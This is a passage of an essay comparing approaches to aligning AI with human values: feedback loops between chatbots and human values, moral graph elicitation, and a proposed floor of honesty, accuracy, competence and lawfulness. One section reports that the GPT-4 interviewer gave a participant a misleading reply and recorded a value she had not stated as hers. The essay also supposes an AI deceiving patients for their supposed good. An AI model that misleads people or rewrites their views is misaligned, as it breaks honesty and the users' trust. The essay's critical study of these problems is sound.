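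They also looked at what happened when OpenAI replaced a model with a newer version trained on more recent human data. On their main measure, diversity turned downwards after all three replacements they could study. Other measures supported this for two replacements and gave mixed results for the third. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two results were statistically significant.

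That evidence is suggestive at best, because a new version of a chatbot may refuse different requests or be better at different tasks, which would change what people write without opinions feeding back between them and the chatbot. A less varied set of topics also falls far short of lock-in. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred and suggest randomised experiments, which companies with their own chatbots could run most easily.

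Even a weak feedback loop between an AI and human values would make those values harder to forecast. ProgressGym argues that extrapolation avoids lock-in because the AI aims at what people would have valued without its influence. In the published pseudocode for PG-Coevolve, the AI does learn each century's preferences from the historical model, which it has not influenced. A real AI would have no such population to learn from, so after a few rounds it would be extrapolating a trend that it had helped to create.

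### Asking people which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) leave it to people to judge what counts as an improvement. They define a value as something a person looks for when making a choice and cares about for more than practical reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may look for a place that is open and suited to intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects what the person cherishes about the friendship.

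Their method, moral graph elicitation, begins with a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot. In one of their three questions, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave properly when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time on the computer. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asks each participant what should guide the answer. If she replies with a slogan or a rule, it asks what good the rule protects, when she last made a similar choice, or whom she admires for choosing well. It then writes a "values card", a short list of what she pays attention to. She can ask for changes until the card seems right.

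In the next stage, GPT-4 writes a short story about a fictional person who moves from the value on one card to the value on another, and participants say whether the person became wiser. Here, value A counts as wiser than value B in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B, because A makes clear what was important about B or balances it with something else that matters. If most participants agree that the person became wiser, an arrow joins the two cards. The cards and arrows together form the moral graph.

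On the homework question, participants thought that someone trying to motivate a child became wiser by moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity. They didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, which seemed important in a different way. The graph can therefore leave some values unranked, much as a person's preferences can.

Klingefjord and colleagues find the leading values with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. If some people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, part of the support for A passes to D. They compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then asking those people the same question.

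Five hundred Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation, tried the method. The other two questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion and from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. Participants typically took 15 minutes, and the result was a graph with 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had a fair position in the graph, even where others had judged another value wiser. On the questions about legitimacy, the method scored higher than a process in which 300 people submitted and voted on general statements. Such processes can produce principles like "The AI should be fun", which give a model little guidance about homework or abortion.

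There was also some sign that the values of people with relevant experience rose in the ranking without anyone appointing experts. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it climbed in the PageRank ordering but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but it is an example of one value on one question and not much of a test.

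### Manipulation, and who writes the words

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that the interviews make the graph hard to manipulate. A campaign can more easily persuade people to repeat a slogan than give them a history of choices they never made. Anyone can also trace a winning value back to the participants who supplied it. To test the first point, the researchers had a language model rate how ideological each person's opening message was. People who opened with slogans were just as likely as others to say that their final card expressed what they cared about.

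This result shows that ideological participants were satisfied, but it does not show that an organised group would have failed to shift the graph. The researchers limit their claim to well-meaning people who defer to a slogan, and leave hackers and determined bad actors for later work.

The language model has a less visible influence. It conducts the interviews, writes the cards, helps decide which cards express the same value and invents the stories. In a transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues published, a Christian woman began by calling abortion murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she recalled once thinking she was pregnant and said she would have had an abortion at the time. That answer is far more informative than her opening statement. The chatbot then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", which says that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs.

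She objected because she wanted this only for Christians and thought that encouraging anyone else's faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card would guide ChatGPT's interactions with her specifically. That was misleading, since the study aimed to build a shared target for models that serve everyone. She accepted the card, repeating that it should apply only to fellow Christians, but the card doesn't include that condition. Many people will prefer the card to what she meant, but the language model had improved her value by its own standards and then recorded the improved version as hers.

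The stories raise a similar problem because each presents only one side of an argument. The researchers instruct GPT-4 to work out what two values are "really about" and what the second clarifies about the first, and they craft the stories to suggest a gain in wisdom. For example, a participant might read how someone discovered that curiosity drives achievement better than discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by having GPT-4 write every story in both directions and showing each version to half the participants. If most people also thought that someone became wiser by moving from curiosity to discipline, the arrow between the two values would reflect the storytelling.

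The method also has a version of the problem with chains of approved changes. Participants judge one step at a time, and PageRank adds the steps together. In a follow-up, 89% of participants whose value had lost to a neighbouring one endorsed the winner. If each step in a five-step chain had the same independent chance of approval, about 56% of people (0.89⁵) would accept all five. The true figure could be higher or lower, for example because people who accept one step may be more likely to accept the next. Researchers could easily measure it by showing people the value at the far end of the chain as well as the one next to theirs.

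This matters more for what the researchers hope to do later. They imagine a superintelligent AI adding new values and arrows to the graph, with people or weaker AI systems checking each addition. They contrast this with CEV, which they think treats people as black boxes and leaves the AI to simulate what they might want. People can read the graph, which is an advantage over such a simulation. But Armstrong 7 also reached his values through steps that each looked acceptable, so the checkers would need to compare the newest values with the oldest.

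In the trial, people did much of the extrapolating, and GPT-4 proposed the directions they could move in. Mistakes should be fairly simple to reverse before a model is trained on the graph, since researchers can delete an arrow or interview more people. They had not yet trained a model on it, so nobody knows how closely one would follow the cards or how hard it would be to correct after training. A sample of Americans also can't show what people elsewhere would judge wiser.

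### A floor under human wishes

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* against making people's values the main target. They cite UNICEF's estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. In some countries most adults think so, and an AI that faithfully represented local values there would have to endorse hitting children. Surveying more people would not help, because the problem is what they value.

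Their alternative is a floor of four commitments: competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. An AI should pursue competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. The other three constrain how it may do so, and it may not trade them for better results. If no helpful answer satisfies all three, it should refuse. Above the floor, it should adapt to people in matters such as language and manners, and also in real disagreements about values, such as how much weight to give to family or to economic growth.

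The constraints allow much ordinary persuasion. An AI may write an enthusiastic sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. If a law requires it to leave something out, as European rules on delisting search results do, it should comply as narrowly as possible and disclose the omission where it legally can. If a law requires it to assert something false, it should decline to discuss the subject if the law permits silence. If it doesn't, Kazeev and Phan accept that developers will have to obey or leave the market.

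The floor differs most clearly from CEV when a lie would be beneficial. Suppose that patients are more likely to keep taking a medicine if they overestimate its chance of working, and that humanity, after full reflection, would approve of deceiving them for this reason. An AI that followed CEV would exaggerate the chance. An AI bound by the floor could choose what to emphasise and when to bring up bad news, as an honest doctor would. But it could not give a false figure, because even correctly extrapolated wishes may not override the floor.

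Kazeev and Phan defend this by pointing out that people can check each commitment today against something other than approval. People can compare an AI's claims with the facts and its advice with the outcome. For honesty, they can test whether the confidence it expresses matches its internal probabilities. No such test exists yet for CEV's answer. Kazeev and Phan add that CEV already depends on accuracy and competence, since working out what people would want if they knew more requires getting the facts right.

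This is a good reason to insist on accuracy and honesty in an extrapolating agent. It would stop the agent from changing Ruth's mind with invented facts about her church, and probably from deliberately telling her only the true facts that favor one side, because the paper counts strategic omission as dishonest. But the floor mainly restricts the agent's methods and leaves open which values a person ends up with. Honest, competent and law-abiding agents could still lead someone through Armstrong's seven revisions.

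Lawfulness is the weakest part of the floor. According to Kazeev and Phan, 67 countries still criminalise consensual sex between people of the same sex, and hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. In those places the law may support the values they most want to exclude. They reply that by the rule of law they mean rules that apply predictably and equally to everyone, not obedience to every statute, and that an AI may refuse some lawful requests. An AI could therefore refuse to help the police find gay couples. It is less clear whether it could help a couple avoid the police, because Kazeev and Phan also say that AI should not help people evade "legitimate adjudication" and don't explain how to recognise a legitimate court.

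Even their example of hitting children goes beyond the four commitments. Accuracy requires an AI to tell parents about the evidence that physical punishment harms children's development and mental health, and competence requires it to suggest methods that work better. That would be enough for many parents. But a parent who accepts the evidence and still thinks obedience is worth the harm is making a value judgement, and nothing in the four commitments shows that he is wrong. To rule out his view, Kazeev and Phan would need a further commitment, such as protecting children from violence. It would be easy to defend, but unlike the four, it would rest on a moral conviction rather than an external benchmark.

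The floor itself also involves some extrapolation. Kazeev and Phan present it as what people aspire to when they think about the AI they would like to have, as opposed to what they reward in the moment. People do say that they want honest and accurate AI, so this is a short step from their stated wishes, but Kazeev and Phan still take it for them. The floor is "non-negotiable", but its text should be public, with numbered versions and stated reasons, and open to challenge from the people it affects. That would allow someone to correct a mistake in it, though much would depend on who decides whether a challenge succeeds, which the paper doesn't specify.

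The paper reports no experiments, so nobody knows what a model trained this way would be like. Its approach could be combined with either of the others. A floor would stop a forecasting AI from deceiving people on the grounds that those living in the twenty-second century will approve, and it would exclude a values card under which a chatbot would comfort the dying with falsehoods. But it would not settle whether the boy with the unfinished homework needs more discipline or more curiosity.
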